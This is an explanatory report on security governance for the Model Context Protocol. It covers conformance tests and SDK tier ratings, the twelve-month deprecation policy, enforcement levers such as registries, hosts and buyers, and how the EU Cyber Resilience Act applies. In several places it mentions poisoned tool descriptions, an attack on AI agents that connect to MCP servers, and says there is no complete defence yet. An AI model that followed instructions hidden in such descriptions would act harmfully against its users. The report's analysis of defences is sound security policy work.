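MCP's conformance tests became available on 23 January 2026, and ratings of the official SDKs followed a month later, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. The test program checks a server by connecting to it as a client would, and checks a client by starting it and acting as the server in a scenario such as logging in.

SEP-2484, a proposal listed as final in the Model Context Protocol project's official index, requires such tests for new proposals that change behaviour another program can observe, such as a message or an error code. The maintainers require either a test for each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal or a written reason for omitting the test. An SDK that breaks a MUST fails the test, one that ignores a SHOULD gets a warning, and a MAY needs no test.

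The rule exempts proposals that only advise developers on hardening their software, as well as requirements about what a user sees on the screen. The suite can therefore check whether a client rejects a login response from the wrong service, but not whether a consent prompt is clear or even appears. The rule also doesn't apply to older proposals or require security tests for anything beyond the requirements in each proposal.

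The results determine an SDK's rating. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable test and a Tier 2 SDK must pass at least 80% of them, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Tier 1 maintainers must also resolve critical bugs within seven days, including any vulnerability with a severity of 7.0 or more. This deadline would now apply to the TypeScript flaw. An SDK that keeps failing tests for four weeks can lose its tier, but developers can still download and use it.

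The official PHP SDK shows how uneven the results can be. In an August 2026 audit, it passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. It failed 38 of the 39 scored login scenarios. Its maintainers had openly listed these gaps, and the audit put the SDK in Tier 3. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced that the Ruby SDK had reached Tier 1 with a full pass rate.

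An implementation can get a perfect conformance score despite failing some tests, because not all tests are scored. In Hex's *Conformance evidence*, the developers of an independent implementation report passing all 37 scored server scenarios for the July version. The suite ran 50 scenarios, but 13 weren't scored, including nine failures for an optional extension that the developers had disabled. The scores also aren't direct evidence about finished products, because the makers of hosts and servers don't have to run the suite.

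### Twelve months of notice and exposure

Before 2026, MCP's maintainers had no fixed procedure for retiring features. For example, they added message batching in March 2025 and removed it less than three months later. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) introduced the current minimum of twelve months' notice, counted from the release that marks a feature as deprecated.

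Removal takes effect only with a new release, so the maintainers can't remove a feature on the day the twelve months end. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date for features deprecated in July 2026, including Dynamic Client Registration. But the maintainers now publish in spring and autumn, so the first regular release that can drop these features comes in autumn 2027, about 14 months after the deprecation.

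For active security risks, the core maintainers can shorten the notice to 90 days if a vulnerability has a published advisory or is known to be exploited, and no other mitigation exists. Here too, the release calendar may affect the timing of removal more than the policy does. If researchers found such a flaw in a feature not yet deprecated in December 2026, the maintainers could deprecate the feature in the release of 30 March 2027 and remove it in the autumn. Unless they published an extra release, the flawed feature would stay in the specification for about nine months after the discovery.

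Dynamic Client Registration probably doesn't qualify for the exception, despite the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in nearly all the servers they tested. Login services can reduce the danger in other ways, for example by showing users where the code will go.

The long notice period protects people whose software would otherwise stop working, including small teams that update once or twice a year. It also gives attackers longer to exploit a weak feature. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote "None identified" under the policy's security implications, adding that an orderly way to retire unsafe features would help security indirectly. An IETF document following RFC 3552 would also have had to discuss the longer exposure.

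Removing a feature from the specification doesn't end the exposure either, because an SDK can keep supporting older versions. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the official Python SDK still implements all five features retired in July, each with a warning. But Delimarsky points out that if an SDK supports only the newest version, a developer who skips a year of updates could lose a working feature without ever seeing the warning.

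The July release departed from this pattern for its largest change. The maintainers removed sessions outright, arguing that such a basic redesign needed a clean break. They are therefore willing to break existing software for a change they consider important enough, and a future security fix might qualify.

### Where a rule can be enforced

Nobody has to follow MCP's specification, but several kinds of organisation can refuse to ship, list, host or buy software that ignores it.

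| Instrument | Who acts | What is checked | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | MCP's SDK maintainers | Messages sent by official SDKs | It exposed the PHP SDK's missing login checks, but nobody has measured an effect on attacks |
| Safer SDK default | SDK maintainers | Nothing, since the protection comes with the update | AutoRun infections fell by more than half after a similar change |
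| Warning or refusal in the client | Makers of hosts and browsers | Each connection | HTTPS spread faster around the time of Chrome's warnings, but other causes overlapped |
| Admission rule | Registries | Publishers and packages | Worms continued to spread through npm, where most protections were optional or new |
| Hosting condition | Cloud companies | Servers on their own platforms | No measured effect on security |
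| Purchasing condition | Large companies and governments | Suppliers' products | Card-industry rules made HTTPS normal for payments but not elsewhere |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Products and their makers' procedures | Too early to judge for the EU's new law |

A default in an SDK requires the least effort from developers, but it doesn't reach those who write their own code or don't update. A popular host can put pressure on all server developers who want to reach its users, including those who don't use an official SDK. However, the host's maker risks losing customers to a host that still connects to every server.

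Cloud companies can act faster than the protocol's maintainers. Google Cloud gave users three months, from 30 April to 30 July 2026, to stop managing MCP servers through one of its older services. That was a product change, not a security measure, but a company could set a similar deadline for servers that don't require a login. It would not affect servers on a rival's platform or on people's own computers.

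Bucknall and colleagues suggest repeating the HTTPS approach for MCP, with free tools that scan and certify servers, SDK warnings about uncertified ones, and large buyers that insist on certification. It matters that the free tools come first. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates more than two years before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page as not secure, so small sites could already comply cheaply. MCP's maintainers are taking a similarly gradual approach to the OAuth mix-up defence, which they recommend to login services now and expect to require later.

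Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a limit. HTTPS was already a finished technique that site owners only had to adopt, but nobody yet has a complete defence against poisoned tool descriptions. If a host required one now, developers would have nothing reliable to install.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers connected devices and software that companies supply in the EU as part of their business. It therefore applies to agent products, although it does not mention agent protocols.

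From 11 September 2026, the Act requires manufacturers to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. Nearly all the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, ship them with secure default settings and handle new vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

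These duties fall mainly on product makers. Because MCP's specification is not a product, the Act doesn't require its maintainers to change it. A company that sells an agent host must take care in choosing the components it builds in, including free SDKs, and report any vulnerability it finds in them to their maintainers. It could not answer a complaint about unsafe stdio commands just by blaming the SDK. Anthropic also considers host makers responsible for safeguards against such commands, but the Act enforces that responsibility with fines.

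Open-source organisations have lighter duties. The Act calls an organisation a steward if it gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation probably counts as one for MCP's official SDKs. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but they can't be fined. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties.

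Much of the MCP ecosystem may therefore fall outside the Act's strictest rules. A hobbyist who gives away a server isn't a manufacturer. A company that offers a remote server purely as an online service probably isn't covered for that server either, unless it sells a product that needs the server to work. Other EU security rules may still apply to the company. The Act will probably influence MCP most through host makers that want SDKs with defaults they can defend to a regulator.

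### Objections to strict requirements

Strict rules can exclude small developers. If hosts accepted only software built with Tier 1 SDKs, developers using PHP would have to switch languages or wait for the PHP SDK's maintainers to finish the missing login features. A large company could pay engineers to add them. This objection to strict rules is strongest when compliance is expensive. HTTPS became practical for small sites once others had paid for the certificates and written the installation software. MCP developers would need the same help before the rules took effect.

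A requirement can also keep a poor solution in place. Dynamic Client Registration seemed a reasonable answer to a real problem in March 2025, but the maintainers had deprecated it by July 2026. If a law or a large buyer had required it, developers might have had to keep using it after a better method was available, as South Korean banks did with ActiveX. Rules that specify a result, such as "secure default settings", avoid this problem because developers can change the method. But they are harder to test, and a small firm may need a lawyer to find out whether it complies.

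Finally, developers may satisfy a rule without making anyone safer. A server can pass all its conformance tests and still supply a poisoned tool description, because the tests check how messages work, not whether their content is honest. Similarly, criminals can get valid HTTPS certificates for fraudulent sites, because a certificate shows only who controls the web address. Google replaced Chrome's padlock symbol in 2023 after finding that many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy. Users could easily misread a "certified" label on an MCP server in the same way.
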